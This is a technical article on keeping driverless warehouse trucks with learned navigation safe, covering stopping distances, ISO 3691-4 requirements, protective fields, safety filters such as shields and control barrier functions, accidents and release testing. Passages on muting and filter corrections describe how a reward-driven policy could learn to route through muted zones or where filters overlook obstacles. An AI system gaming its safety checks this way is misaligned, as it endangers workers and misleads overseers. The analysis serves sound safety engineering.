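$S_A$ is the stopping distance, and the other terms are safety margins. $Z_G$ is a general margin of 100 mm for measurement error, and $Z_R$ adds 200 mm if there are retro-reflectors within a metre of the field's edge. $Z_F$ allows for feet, because the scanner detects a leg above the foot and a low truck could run over the toes. $Z_B$ allows for brakes that weaken with use. DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, studied mistakes in setting such fields on vehicles. It stresses that whoever sets the field must add the manufacturer's margins, because scanners measure imprecisely at the fringes.

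A protective field long enough for full speed would stop a slow truck whenever it approached a rack. Trucks therefore switch between fields, and Leuze, another sensor maker, offers scanners that store up to 100 field configurations. A truck can select a field based on its direction of travel and its speed, which encoders measure from wheel rotation. SICK requires two encoders with separate cables and power supplies because a break in a shared cable could go unnoticed. The timing of the switch also matters because someone may already be standing in the new field when it becomes active. Many trucks also have a larger warning field and slow down when an object enters it. According to SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle*, this prevents people and objects from frequently entering the protective field.

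### What ISO 3691-4 requires

Under the older European standard, EN 1525, personnel detection only had to generate a signal that enabled the brakes to stop the truck. The testing company TÜV Rheinland explains in *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* that the newer standard requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts, or those of its load, touch a stationary person. The manufacturer therefore has to assess the scanner, controller and brakes as one system.

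The 2020 edition lists 27 safety functions with a minimum performance level for each. Personnel detection and control of the service brakes need PL d, and control of the parking brake needs PL b. Steering has no required level. According to DGUV, a level set by a product standard replaces the designer's own estimate. Misuraca also arrived at PL d for stopping in front of a person. The usual type of safety scanner cannot support a level higher than PL d, according to *How AGV protective fields influence productivity*.

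The 2023 edition of the ISO standard has separate clauses on braking, overspeed detection and the detection of persons in the path. Control Engineering's *Ensuring AGV safety with standards compliance* describes how the edition combines personnel detection, speed control and braking control to address the risk of collision. Engineers use test bodies instead of people in the standard's detection tests. The scanner's resolution matters in these tests. SICK considers 70 mm sufficient on a vehicle because the scanner moves. On a fixed machine, a low-mounted scanner with that resolution can miss a leg when its beams pass on either side of the ankle.

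A truck that meets these requirements will stop before it hits a person standing still in its path, with the reliability of PL d, provided that the scan plane crosses the person's body, the correct field is active, and the brakes perform as documented.

### How far a truck travels before it stops

If a truck drives at speed $v$, reacts after time $t$ and then brakes with constant deceleration $a$, its stopping distance is

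$$s = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The first term is the distance the truck travels before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. For a hypothetical truck with $t = 0.3$ s and $a = 1.0$ m/s², the total stopping distance is 1.58 m at 1.5 m/s and 2.60 m at 2.0 m/s. Increasing the speed by a third increases the stopping distance by almost two thirds, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

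Weaker braking has a similar effect. If $a$ falls to 0.6 m/s², the truck needs 2.33 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. Suppose its protective field at that speed is 1.90 m long, enough for normal braking plus margins. Even if the scanner and controller work perfectly and trigger the stop when a standing person is at the edge of the field, the truck still reaches them at about 0.7 m/s.

A learned policy can influence some of these quantities, so the safety system has to limit them independently.

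| Quantity | How a learned policy can affect it | What has to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | It commands the speed directly | Overspeed detection based on the measured speed |
| Response time | It has no effect if the safety chain uses separate hardware | The tested response times of the scanner and controller |
| Deceleration | It chooses the floor, the slope and the sharpness of turns | Field lengths based on the worst floor, slope and load allowed |
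| Active field | It changes speed and direction | Field selection based on measured motion, not on the policy's command |

If the navigation software selected the protective field itself, an error in the learned policy could combine a high speed with a short field, and the truck would detect a person too late.

### The argument that any policy is safe

A new navigation policy can be unsafe even if the safety function is unchanged. The policy doesn't slow down a separate scanner, assuming that the detection of people does not itself learn (EU law treats detection that learns separately). But for every policy to be safe, the safety function would have to cover every hazard that navigation can cause, its assumptions about load, floor, clearance and zone would have to hold wherever the policy drives, and more frequent stops would have to leave the risk unchanged. Abi Hana and colleagues recorded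 collisions in their Idealworks trials although the safety scanner was active, which is a practical reason not to rely on the scanner alone.

### People who move, and objects outside the field

SICK calculates a vehicle's protective field from its speed alone, assuming that the person "recognizes the danger and stands still". TÜV Rheinland likewise says that ISO 3691-4 does not cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path.

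The size of this gap depends on how people walk. SICK's manual uses an approach speed of 1.6 m/s for fixed machines. At that speed, someone walking towards the invented truck would cover 2.88 m in the 1.8 seconds it takes to stop from 1.5 m/s. To stop before they met, the truck would need a field of about 4.5 m instead of 1.58 m, excluding margins. Even the general standard on the positioning of safeguards, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), does not cover people who run, jump or fall.

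Suppose a picker steps out from between two racks, 0.8 m in front of the truck. If the truck is travelling at 1.5 m/s, it will still be moving at more than 1.2 m/s when it reaches the picker, but at 0.9 m/s it would stop after 0.68 m, just short of the picker. Whether the picker gets hurt can therefore depend on how fast the policy drives the truck past gaps in the racks, even if the scanner and brakes are the same.

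Predicting movement helps with some of these cases. The autonomous forklift in *ADAPT* (2025), designed for construction sites, tracks moving objects and checks for possible collisions using their predicted movement, its own speed and deceleration, and a minimum distance. It stops for an obstacle rather than steering around it. But if a person is hidden behind a rack until the last moment, the forklift has no earlier tracking data from which to predict their movement.

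Other hazards are above or below the scan plane. A scanner near the floor can detect a table's legs but miss its top, much as the robot in *Beyond Imitation* steered under a table that was too low for it. If the scanner is raised, SICK warns that people may be able to crawl beneath a scan plane more than 300 mm above the floor. Leuze promotes using one scanner for both protection and navigation, but a navigation policy that relies only on that scanner misses the same tabletop as the safety system.

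Additional sensors can narrow these gaps. SICK's *High-tech integration made easy* (2023) describes a camera with a three-dimensional protective field that detects obstacles above the scan plane. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) proposes projecting a laser stripe near the robot and raising an alert when an object interrupts it. Each sensor covers a particular area, so an engineer still has to compare the covered volume with everything the truck and its load can hit.

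That volume includes the load and any trailers as well as the truck. ISO defines the path as the area they sweep together, and SICK (2022) requires the field to cover the width of the loaded vehicle, with turning considered separately. For example, a truck 1.2 m wide might carry a centred load of the same width and 3 m long. When the truck pivots on the spot, the corners of the load sweep a circle with a radius of 1.62 m, more than a metre beyond the line of the truck's sides. At a turn rate of 0.5 radians per second, the corners move at 0.8 m/s while the centre of the truck is stationary. A policy that replaces wide curves with pivots can save time but swing the load through a space where people stand.

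The stop itself can also cause harm. Consider an unsecured cylinder on the pallet, 0.23 m across with its centre of gravity 0.75 m above its base. It begins to tip when the sideways or forward acceleration exceeds about

$$9.81 \times \frac{0.115}{0.75} \approx 1.5 \text{ m/s}^2$$

so it stays upright if the truck brakes at 1.0 m/s² in a straight line. In a curve, the truck also accelerates sideways at $v\omega$, where $\omega$ is the turn rate. At 1.5 m/s and 0.8 radians per second this is 1.2 m/s², and the two accelerations combine to $\sqrt{1.0^2 + 1.2^2} \approx 1.56$ m/s². The cylinder can now topple onto someone beside the truck, whom the field in front was never meant to protect.

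Stopped trucks can also trap people. Two trucks that halt at opposite ends of a narrow aisle may block the escape route, even though both are in the state defined as safe by the safety system. A protective stop cannot move a truck to a better place, so the navigation system or a person would have to move the trucks away.

### Conditions that depend on the route

The manufacturer's documented braking figure applies to a particular load, floor and brake condition. SICK's *Identifying, assessing and minimizing risks* lists braking behaviour and the condition of the route among the factors a designer must consider when selecting safety functions. A policy that finds a quicker way down a ramp changes the condition of the route. With the same braking force, a 4 per cent downhill slope reduces deceleration by about 0.4 m/s². The invented truck therefore brakes at 0.6 m/s² instead of 1.0 and needs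 2.33 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. A protective field sized for a level floor would be too short, even though the policy had not raised the speed.

Clearance also depends on the route. In the 2020 edition, a truck with more than 500 mm of free space ahead and on both sides may drive at its rated speed while personnel detection is active. If learning moves the truck's usual path 200 mm closer to a rack and leaves only 400 mm there, this permission no longer applies. The change may not trigger the scanner, because the designer may have shaped its field to exclude racks beside the truck.

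At transfer stations, gates and narrow rack aisles, fixed objects would otherwise keep the truck permanently stopped, so the safety system temporarily switches off, or mutes, personnel detection. The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs points out that the system must then establish the truck's position with PL d. For the clearances just described, TÜV Rheinland gives a maximum speed of 0.3 m/s with muted detection, and the area must have floor markings or extra warnings and count as an operating hazard zone.

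If the reward counts a protective stop as lost time, muting gives a learning system an incentive to route trucks through muted areas, where they never lose time to such stops. The low speed limit in those areas may outweigh this advantage, but on a busy floor it may not. The policy could then send more trucks through the places where the standard relies on slow driving and warnings.

### Whether more stops mean more risk

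The best support for the argument is that the performance level limits the risk from equipment failure. Suppose the earlier hypothetical fleet of 100 trucks has a total of 0.4 dangerous failures of the stopping function a year, which is within the range for PL d, and a daily check finds any failure. Suppose also that stops become necessary at random times and that a truck collides if it fails to make one. If each truck needs to stop once every ten days, about 5 per cent of failures lead to a collision before the next check, or 0.02 collisions a year. If each truck needs to stop 20 times a day, about 95 per cent do, or 0.38 a year. Even hundreds of stops a day could not raise the figure above 0.4, because each failure can cause only one collision before someone repairs it.

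No such ceiling applies when the equipment works but the truck cannot stop in time. Suppose that in one of every 100,000 encounters that trigger a stop, the person has stepped out too close to the truck. At one stop per truck every ten days, the fleet has such an encounter about once in 27 years. At 20 stops per truck per day, it has about seven a year. A policy that routes trucks past a busy workstation more often increases the number of these encounters, and a better scanner would not reduce it if the stopping distance stayed the same.

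Very frequent stops can eventually wear out the hardware too. Misuraca explains that the life of an electromechanical part depends on how often it switches, and that manufacturers state it as the B10 value, the number of cycles after which 10 per cent of parts have failed. A hypothetical relay with a B10 of 400,000 cycles would reach that number in about 55 years at 20 stops a day, but in five and a half years at 200. The performance level calculation uses an expected switching rate, so if learning raises the rate far above it, an engineer has to redo the calculation or replace the relay earlier.

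### What speed limits and forbidden zones can add

A manufacturer can address many of these objections by limiting what the policy can do as well as guarding against its mistakes. The prototype with safety functions in its wheels has a top speed of about 1.4 m/s and a separate zone that slows it as it approaches an obstacle. In the two-aisle example, a fixed ban on aisle B would have kept the truck away from the packing station however its value estimates changed. If the plant needs that aisle, a speed limit of 0.8 m/s there would shorten the invented truck's stopping distance to 0.56 m, so it would stop before reaching a person who stepped out 0.8 m ahead.

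These limits work only if the learned policy cannot override them. A high penalty on the navigation map makes a truck less likely to enter an aisle but doesn't prevent it from entering. A zone limit counts as protection at PL d only if the system that determines the truck's position also meets PL d, and the ordinary pose estimate from map matching usually has no performance level. A truck approaching a forbidden zone at 2.0 m/s must also start its stopping sequence at least 2.60 m before the boundary, plus the possible error in its position.

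Limiting the turn rate to 0.5 radians per second can keep the cylinder from toppling, because it reduces the combined acceleration to 1.25 m/s², below the tipping threshold. Such limits do little to prevent a collision with the tabletop above the scan plane. That hazard requires another sensor or a cleared route. A forbidden zone also doesn't help if the plant moves its packing station without moving the zone.

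Speed limits also slow the fleet. At 0.8 m/s, a vehicle takes 37.5 seconds to travel a 30 m aisle instead of 20, and Control Engineering notes that current practice applies speed limits for human presence even when nobody is there. This puts pressure on operators to relax the limits, especially if learning was supposed to make the fleet faster. But with a fixed limit, an engineer can assess the worst case, and the assessment remains valid while the policy learns within that limit.

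### Accidents with driverless trucks

Fatal accidents with driverless trucks have already happened without any sign that learning was involved. In December 2015, a dock coordinator at a water bottling company in Washington State died when the raised forks of a laser-guided vehicle came down on him. According to Safety+Health's *FACEValue*, when a vehicle's sensors detected an object or worker in its path, it stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker removed the obstacle. The investigation report, *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), says that strips of plastic torn from pallet wrapping often obstructed the sensors.

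Investigators believe that he was trying to remove such a piece of plastic from the forks without first putting the vehicle in emergency stop mode. According to *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, from the US public health agency CDC, he was probably bending or kneeling under the forks, outside the path of the sensor. Once the plastic was gone, the vehicle restarted automatically. Frequent stops therefore carry a further risk, because each one that needs manual clearing brings a worker close to the machine.

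An earlier death happened at a Kraft warehouse in Granite City, Illinois, where colleagues found an employee pinned between a laser-guided AGV and a metal rack. He oversaw the site's AGVs. The trade magazine MH&L published *Death by AGV is a Tragic Surprise* while investigators were still at work, so the article does not establish why the AGV failed to stop. In MH&L's *Fate's Often our Cruelest Teacher* (2012), a spokesman for OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, said this kind of accident was new to him.

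*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 of these accidents, which resulted in 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges* reports that the researcher Larry Layne counted 41 robot-related deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2017. Stationary robots accounted for 83 per cent of them, which leaves about seven deaths for all other robots. These counts cannot show whether a driverless truck is safer than a forklift with a driver, because they are not adjusted for the hours that the machines worked near people.

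The published accounts of the two deaths do not mention learned navigation, and the vehicles in the 2015 case navigated by lasers and fixed reflectors. The injury totals separate mobile robots from stationary ones but do not show which robots learn. Since no manufacturer has documented a truck that learns to drive while operating among workers, the lack of accidents attributed to learning is little evidence of how safe such a truck would be.

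## Software filters that check each learned command

A safety filter is software between the navigation policy and the motor controller. It checks each command and changes or blocks any that would violate a safety condition. It can act earlier than a protective stop, which acts only once someone or something is inside the protective field. The filter can stay the same even if the policy changes after every trip.

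The four main designs are switching to a backup controller, shields, control barrier functions and predictive filters. Each predicts what the truck will do next, so it depends on a correct model of the truck and correct information about its surroundings.

### Switching to a backup controller

This design, called a Simplex architecture, pairs the learned policy with a simple, trusted backup controller, such as one that only brakes. In each cycle, the switching software reads the truck's position and speed and the policy's command. It calculates where one cycle of that command would take the truck and whether the backup controller could still stop it in time from there. If so, the software sends the command to the motors. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

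Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate the rule with a train that must not pass a point $e$ on the track. The train may accelerate only if

$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e$$

where $x$ is its position, $v$ its speed, $T$ the longest time until the next check, $A$ its acceleration and $B$ its braking deceleration. The first three terms give its position at the next check, and the last is the braking distance from its new speed.

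A hypothetical truck travels at $v$ = 1.5 m/s, can accelerate at $A$ = 0.5 m/s² and brake at $B$ = 1.0 m/s², and has a control cycle of $T$ = 0.2 s. If it accelerates for one cycle, it covers 0.31 m and reaches 1.6 m/s. It then needs 1.28 m to stop, for a total of 1.59 m. The filter therefore allows the learned command to accelerate if 1.7 m of floor is free. If only 1.5 m is free, the backup controller brakes instead, and the truck stops after about 1.13 m.

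The design fails if the real brakes are weaker than $B$, because the switch then comes too late. It can also produce jerky driving, since the policy may command acceleration again as soon as it regains control.

### Shields computed from a formal model

A shield is a rule that determines which actions are permitted in each state of the vehicle. Engineers derive it from a formal model, a mathematical description of how the vehicle and its surroundings can behave. During operation, the shield checks each proposed action against the current state, passes it on if it is permitted, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted one.

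Two papers from 2018 brought the idea into reinforcement learning. Alshiekh and colleagues derived shields from logical specifications, and Fulton and Platzer derived them from formal proofs about the vehicle's controller.

Such a proof rests on an invariant, a condition that stays true from one cycle to the next. For the train, it is

$$x + \frac{v^2}{2B} \le e$$

which means that the train could still stop in time if it braked now. An engineer proves that the condition holds at the start, that every permitted action preserves it, and that the train is safe whenever it holds. The train is then safe after any number of cycles. Since the proof covers every permitted action, it remains valid however much learning changes the policy's choice among them.

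A fixed shield must be designed for the worst brakes the vehicle might have. Feng and colleagues use a shield that becomes less strict as measurements come in. In one of their models, the real acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $u$ is the commanded acceleration and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. The shield relies only on the guaranteed braking, $\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi}$, where $B$ is the commanded braking, $\underline{\theta}$ is a lower bound on $\theta$ and $\bar{\varphi}$ is an upper bound on $\varphi$.

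If a truck commands braking of 1.0 m/s² and its first bounds are 0.7 and 0.1, the guaranteed deceleration is 0.6 m/s², and the shield reserves 1.88 m for braking from 1.5 m/s. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, the guaranteed deceleration rises to 0.85 m/s² and the reserved distance falls to 1.32 m.

Noisy measurements can produce a wrong bound, so each run has a safety budget, the total probability of error that the designers accept. Tightening a bound with noisy measurements uses up part of this budget. The software that selects the measurements must not have access to their values, because it could then pick the favourable ones and overestimate how well the brakes work. In three of the four case studies, the budget was $10^{-7}$ per run. For a hypothetical fleet of 100 trucks, each making 200 trips a day, this budget would allow up to 0.73 unsafe trips a year on average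 if every trip counted as a run.

The case studies ran entirely in simulation. The learning systems crashed on average between 94 and 987 times during training without a shield, depending on the task, and never crashed with one. Shielding reduced performance somewhat. On a hilly track, a train scored 8.3 points without a shield, 7.0 with the adaptive shield and 5.5 with a fixed one.

The design also takes expert work. The four case studies required 32 proofs. Software completed 27 of them with little or no help, and an experienced user could do each of the other five in under an hour. The guarantee applies only if the real environment fits the model. If the model contains only stationary obstacles, the guarantee does not cover a person who walks towards the truck.

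### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h$ measures how far the truck is from breaking a safety condition, with $h \ge 0$ meaning that the condition holds. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada used such functions as filters in 2014 for adaptive cruise control in cars. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h \ge 0$$

so $h$ may shrink quickly while it is large, but must shrink more and more slowly as it nears zero. The number $\alpha$ sets how quickly.

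Suppose that a truck drives straight towards a stationary obstacle at distance $d$ and has to keep a minimum gap $d_0$. Then $h = d - d_0$. Because the distance shrinks at the truck's speed $v$, $dh/dt$ is $-v$ and the condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha(d - d_0)$$

In an invented example with $d = 3.5$ m, $d_0 = 0.5$ m and $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the limit is 1.5 m/s. The filter cuts a command of 1.8 m/s to 1.5 m/s and leaves a command of 1.2 m/s unchanged. The limit falls to 1.0 m/s at a distance of 2.5 m and to 0.5 m/s at 1.5 m.

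The truck has to brake to follow the falling limit. The limit changes at the rate $\alpha \times dh/dt = -\alpha v$, so at 1.5 m/s the truck needs a deceleration of 0.75 m/s². The hypothetical truck can brake at 1.0 m/s² on a level floor.

If $\alpha$ doubles to 1.0, the filter allows 3.0 m/s at the same distance, but following the limit now requires braking at 3.0 m/s². With brakes that achieve 1.0 m/s², the truck would hit the obstacle at about 1.4 m/s, even though the filter had allowed its speed. Learning $\alpha$ therefore changes the safety margin, so $\alpha$ needs a fixed upper bound that learning cannot change. In this simple case, the bound is the weakest braking on any permitted route divided by the top speed. For a top speed of 1.5 m/s, that is 0.67 per second if every route is level, but 0.4 per second if the routes include the ramp where the truck brakes at 0.6 m/s².

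A truck that can also steer can satisfy the condition in more ways. The filter solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, to find the smallest change to the commanded speed and turn rate that satisfies the condition.

### Learning how cautious the barrier should be

No single value of $\alpha$ suits a whole building. If $\alpha$ is too low, the robot may stop at the entrance to a narrow corridor it could safely pass through. If it is too high, the robot may get too close to an obstacle to turn or brake in time.

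In *Soft Actor-Critic-based Control Barrier Adaptation for Robust Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Mohammad and Bezzo (2025) trained a policy that adjusts $\alpha$ as the robot drives. Its inputs include the speed, the commanded motion, and the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. They trained it in 40 simulated layouts, rewarding progress and clearance and penalising violations of the barrier condition.

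They then tested the robot five times in each of 50 other layouts. The table shows how often it reached its goal with each of two controllers for following the planned path. One looks ahead over several steps, and the other only reacts to the current error.

| Barrier | Controller that looks ahead | Controller that reacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 65% |
| Constant $\alpha$ | 78% | 68% |
| Learned $\alpha$ | 98% | 72% |

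With the controller that looks ahead, Mohammad and Bezzo kept the learned $\alpha$ between 0.025 and 0.5. The comparison filter used a constant $\alpha$ of 0.5, so the learned filter could never be less strict. The robot became more cautious near narrow entrances and less so once it had lined up with them. This is good evidence for learning $\alpha$ within fixed limits, although the researchers chose the limits by experiment rather than calculating them from the robot's braking ability. Their barrier also depends on speed and heading, so its values of $\alpha$ do not fit the simple formula above.

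All the obstacles were stationary. The method also worked in demonstrations on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. The software can keep learning after deployment, but the policy from simulation was enough for these demonstrations.

### Barriers built from a policy's known weaknesses

A filter can also use information about where a particular policy tends to fail. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to robots that navigate without a map.

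One method records the situations in which a learned policy chooses unsafe actions during training. After training, it defines a neighbourhood of similar sensor readings around each situation and uses a verification program to find the parts where the policy would probably act unsafely. A barrier function combines these regions with the obstacles that the robot detects as it drives. If a command breaks the resulting condition, a quadratic program makes the smallest correction to the speed and turn rate that satisfies it.

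In a real indoor trial with a small wheeled robot, the learned policy alone reached its goal in 72.7 per cent of runs and collided in 24.9 per cent. With the filter, it always reached the goal and never collided. The policy's training method had aimed for zero collisions, so safety-oriented training had not been enough to prevent them.

The filtered robot had no collisions in ten real trajectories or in 100 simulated ones. Even 100 runs without a collision are statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent. Marzari and colleagues tested the robot indoors with stationary obstacles and left changing environments for future work. They also point out that the filter can free a stuck robot but does not improve its navigation, so the policy still has to find the way to the goal.

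This design also has a weakness for a truck that keeps learning, because the verification program examined one version of the neural network and an update can create unsafe regions elsewhere. The part of the barrier based on detected obstacles would still work, but engineers would have to repeat the verification after each update to keep the rest of the barrier up to date.

### Predictive filters that keep a stopping path

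A predictive filter accepts a command only if it can find a plan that begins with the command and ends safely, for example with the truck at a standstill on free floor. Wabersich and Zeilinger described such a filter for learned controllers in 2021. Its inputs are the truck's state, the proposed command and a model of the surroundings. If it finds no plan for the command, it looks for a similar command that has one. If that also fails, the truck carries out the rest of the last valid plan.

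Suppose a truck drives at 1.5 m/s with 1.5 m of free floor ahead, and the filter checks every 0.2 seconds. The truck would travel 0.30 m in one more cycle and then need 1.125 m to brake at 1.0 m/s². The total is 1.425 m, so the filter accepts the command and stores the braking plan. One cycle later, only 1.2 m remains. Another cycle at this speed would leave too little room to brake, so if the filter finds no alternative, the truck follows the stored plan and stops with 7.5 cm left.

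The barrier with $\alpha = 0.5$ and the same boundary would have limited the truck to 0.75 m/s at the start of this example. The predictive filter allows faster driving because it makes full use of the brakes, but this leaves little room for error. If the truck were on the ramp and the filter still used a braking deceleration of 1.0 m/s², the truck would reach the boundary at 0.9 m/s.

### A vehicle that learned under a filter

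Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Execution*, combined a barrier with a predictive filter to protect a vehicle while its driving policy learned online. The policy proposes a nearby target point. The filter predicts how the vehicle would drive there, then checks that the barrier condition holds at each predicted step and that the path ends in a state from which a backup controller can keep the vehicle safe. If the target fails either check, the filter searches for another, such as one that leads around an obstacle.

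On a real ground vehicle, the policy first learned by imitating 24 demonstrations in which a person drove around obstacles, 12 times on each side. It then learned online in two layouts, one where an obstacle blocked a side that the driver had used and one that required a figure of eight around two obstacles. The researchers updated a single policy from both layouts.

The researchers then froze the policy and tested it in a new layout, a right-angled bend with two obstacles. For this test they switched off the barrier corrections but kept the controller that steers towards the chosen target. The policy completed 19 of 20 runs safely, compared with 11 before online learning. A conventional controller with the barrier and no learned policy completed 17, and a policy trained with another online learning method completed 18. The improvement from 11 to 19 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the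 differences between 17, 18 and 19 could easily be.

The filter also corrected fewer commands after online learning. In the layout with the blocked side, it corrected 4.31 per cent of the original policy's commands and 0.68 per cent of the final policy's. The final policy was faster than the conventional controller in the figure of eight, at 15.4 seconds against 16.7, and kept a slightly larger minimum distance from the obstacles.

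### When a policy comes to rely on its filter

A filtered vehicle can be safe even if its learned policy is not. If the policy commands 1.8 m/s near an obstacle and the filter reduces this to 1.5 m/s, the vehicle arrives safely and the policy is rewarded. Unless the training data record the correction, training reinforces the 1.8 m/s command, because the data show a safe arrival and not the collision that the filter prevented.

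Li and colleagues measured this effect in simulation. They tested each policy with the barrier corrections off, and separately counted how many commands the filter corrected when it was on. The table shows the averages over five training runs.

| Policy | Safe runs without corrections | Commands corrected with the filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Before online learning | 70.0% | 3.33% |
| Learned online from estimated task value alone | 42.0% | 37.11% |
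| Established online learning method (Cal-QL) | 88.0% | 5.25% |
| Full method without learning from corrections | 86.4% | 4.98% |
| Full method | 100.0% | 0.72% |

The policy in the second row learned online with the filter on and became worse. The filter had to correct more than a third of its commands, and without corrections the policy completed fewer than half of its runs safely. The policy trained with Cal-QL drove better than the original without corrections, but needed slightly more of them when the filter was on. An engineer needs to measure both how often the filter corrects a policy and how well the policy drives without it, since neither can be inferred from the other.

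The full method credits the command that the vehicle actually carried out. It also trains the policy to imitate the filter's corrections and to avoid actions that are likely to need corrections later. This extra training has less influence as the predicted need for corrections falls. By contrast, Feng and colleagues recorded the proposed action even when the shield had replaced it, so training did not directly discourage the learner from proposing that action again, although the shielded vehicle stayed safe.

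How much a policy relies on its filter matters because the filter can fail. Suppose that a truck issues ten commands a second for eight hours a day and that its filter misses one needed correction in 100,000. The filter then misses a correction about every 48 days if 0.72 per cent of commands need correcting, and about once a day if 37.11 per cent do. A single miss usually does no harm, because the filter checks the next command a tenth of a second later. But if the filter has not detected an obstacle at all, it misses every correction for that obstacle, and only the policy or the protective stop can prevent a collision.

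A falling correction rate can also be misleading, because a policy that loses reward for every correction could learn to drive where the filter overlooks obstacles, just as it could learn to prefer areas with muted detection. The clearance measured in the figure of eight suggests that the vehicle tested there did not do this. A manufacturer would need similar measurements for its own vehicle, taken independently of the filter's sensors.

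### Where the guarantees stop

The mathematical guarantee in *Beyond Safe Execution* shows how errors in the model of the vehicle add up. If every prediction is exact and the filter always finds an acceptable command, $h$ never falls below zero at the moments when the filter checks it. If reality can be worse than predicted by up to $\epsilon$ in each cycle, the guarantee weakens to

$$h_t \ge \rho^t h_0 - \frac{1-\rho^t}{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

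where $\rho$ is the fraction of $h$ that must remain after each cycle. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second and checks every 0.2 seconds, $\rho$ is about 0.9. An error of just 2 cm per cycle can then add up to 20 cm, so the truck might stop 0.3 m from the obstacle instead of 0.5 m. The minimum gap has to include this error. Even under protection, vehicles in the simulations of Li and colleagues recorded some safety violations during training, far more with the policy that learned from task value alone than with the full method.

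No filter can respond to an obstacle that is missing from its data. Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026) studied this problem in *NavRL++*, using a learned policy for flying and four-legged robots. When they randomly removed moving obstacles from the policy's input in simulation, its success rate fell by more than 5 percentage points. Sensor noise, delays and differences in how the robot responds to commands each lowered the rate by about 1 to 3 points. All of them together lowered it by more than 10 points, and by more than 15 in the most crowded setting. The optional filter on their real robots uses the same detection software as the policy, so both miss any obstacle that the software fails to detect.

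Moving people change the barrier calculation as well. If someone walks towards the truck at speed $w$, the gap shrinks at $v + w$ and the limit becomes

$$v \le \alpha(d - d_0) - w$$

At the earlier distance of 3.5 m, a person walking towards the truck at 1.6 m/s reduces the limit from 1.5 m/s to −0.1 m/s, so the truck would already have to be reversing, possibly towards someone else. A filter that treats the person as stationary would still allow 1.5 m/s. The filter in *NavRL++* includes each obstacle's estimated velocity, but its calculation relies on the obstacle continuing to move the same way, and a picker may turn round between two racks.

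Sometimes no command satisfies all the conditions. The filter in *NavRL++* then commands zero speed, and Xu and colleagues expect this to happen in very cluttered places. In one simulated run by Mohammad and Bezzo, a robot with a constant $\alpha$ of 0.5 collided because it could no longer meet the barrier condition. Feng and colleagues require a proof before deployment that every state satisfying the invariant has at least one permitted action. This is stronger than defaulting to zero speed, but the proof holds only if the model is right.

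Filters can also stop traffic. Two trucks that meet in a narrow aisle may each stop at the minimum gap and wait for the other, even when both filters are working correctly. A lower $\alpha$ makes a truck more likely to stop where it could have passed. As with protective stops, the halted trucks can block an escape route. The fleet manager therefore needs a way to resolve the deadlock, such as by sending one truck back along a route that the filter accepts.

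### Why a research filter is not a rated safety function

None of these studies establishes a performance level for its filter. A performance level applies to the whole chain from sensor to brakes, including what happens when a part fails. A mathematical proof about the filter's rule does not cover a broken cable, a frozen computer or an error in translating the rule into software.

Research filters typically use ordinary cameras, laser scanners and position estimates, which have no safety rating. If the filter shares a computer with the policy, one fault can disable both. The optimisation in a predictive filter must finish before the next command is due, and an average computing time does not show that it always will. A designer would have to specify and test what the truck does when a sensor stops sending data or the calculation overruns.

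A short record of driving without collisions cannot replace this work. PL d allows fewer than $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour. Showing this from driving alone with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 3.4 years for a fleet of 100 trucks running around the clock.

A manufacturer could build a simple barrier into a rated safety controller, using safety-rated measurements of distance and speed. It would have to leave out most of what makes the research filters flexible, such as learned limits and searches for a way around an obstacle. An unrated filter can still be useful if it slows the truck before the protective stop acts, but people's safety still depends on the stop. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the invented truck starts to slow from 1.5 m/s when an obstacle is 3.5 m away, well before the obstacle enters its 1.90 m protective field. If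 learning raised $\alpha$ to 1.2, the filter would allow 1.5 m/s until the obstacle was 1.75 m away, so the protective stop would act first.

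## Testing a changed policy before release

A developer can hold back an offline update that fails its tests. Waymo, which operates driverless cars, sets performance criteria before it launches a new software version and delays the launch if the version does not meet them, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

For a truck fleet, the developer can check the new training data, repeat the tests the old version passed, test the new version in simulation, and run it alongside the old one without letting it steer. If the results are good, a few trucks drive with the new version while the operator monitors them and keeps the old version ready. These steps catch different faults. Even a version that passes all of them has far less statistical evidence behind it than PL d requires for a safety function.

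### Checking the data and repeating old tests

A data check can reveal a faulty sensor, a gap in the logs or a type of object that is missing from the labels. When Abi Hana and colleagues adapted NVIDIA's released model to the Idealworks research centre, they found that it had no category for dollies or iw.hub robots, which were both common there. They added the two categories and trained the model further, but it still recognised these objects poorly. The overlap between the areas it marked and the real ones rose from almost nothing to 26 per cent for iw.hubs and 22 per cent for dollies, compared with 95 per cent for free floor. A data check also cannot reveal a hazard that nobody has thought of, such as Delgrange's forklifts in a shortcut that the training data never covered.

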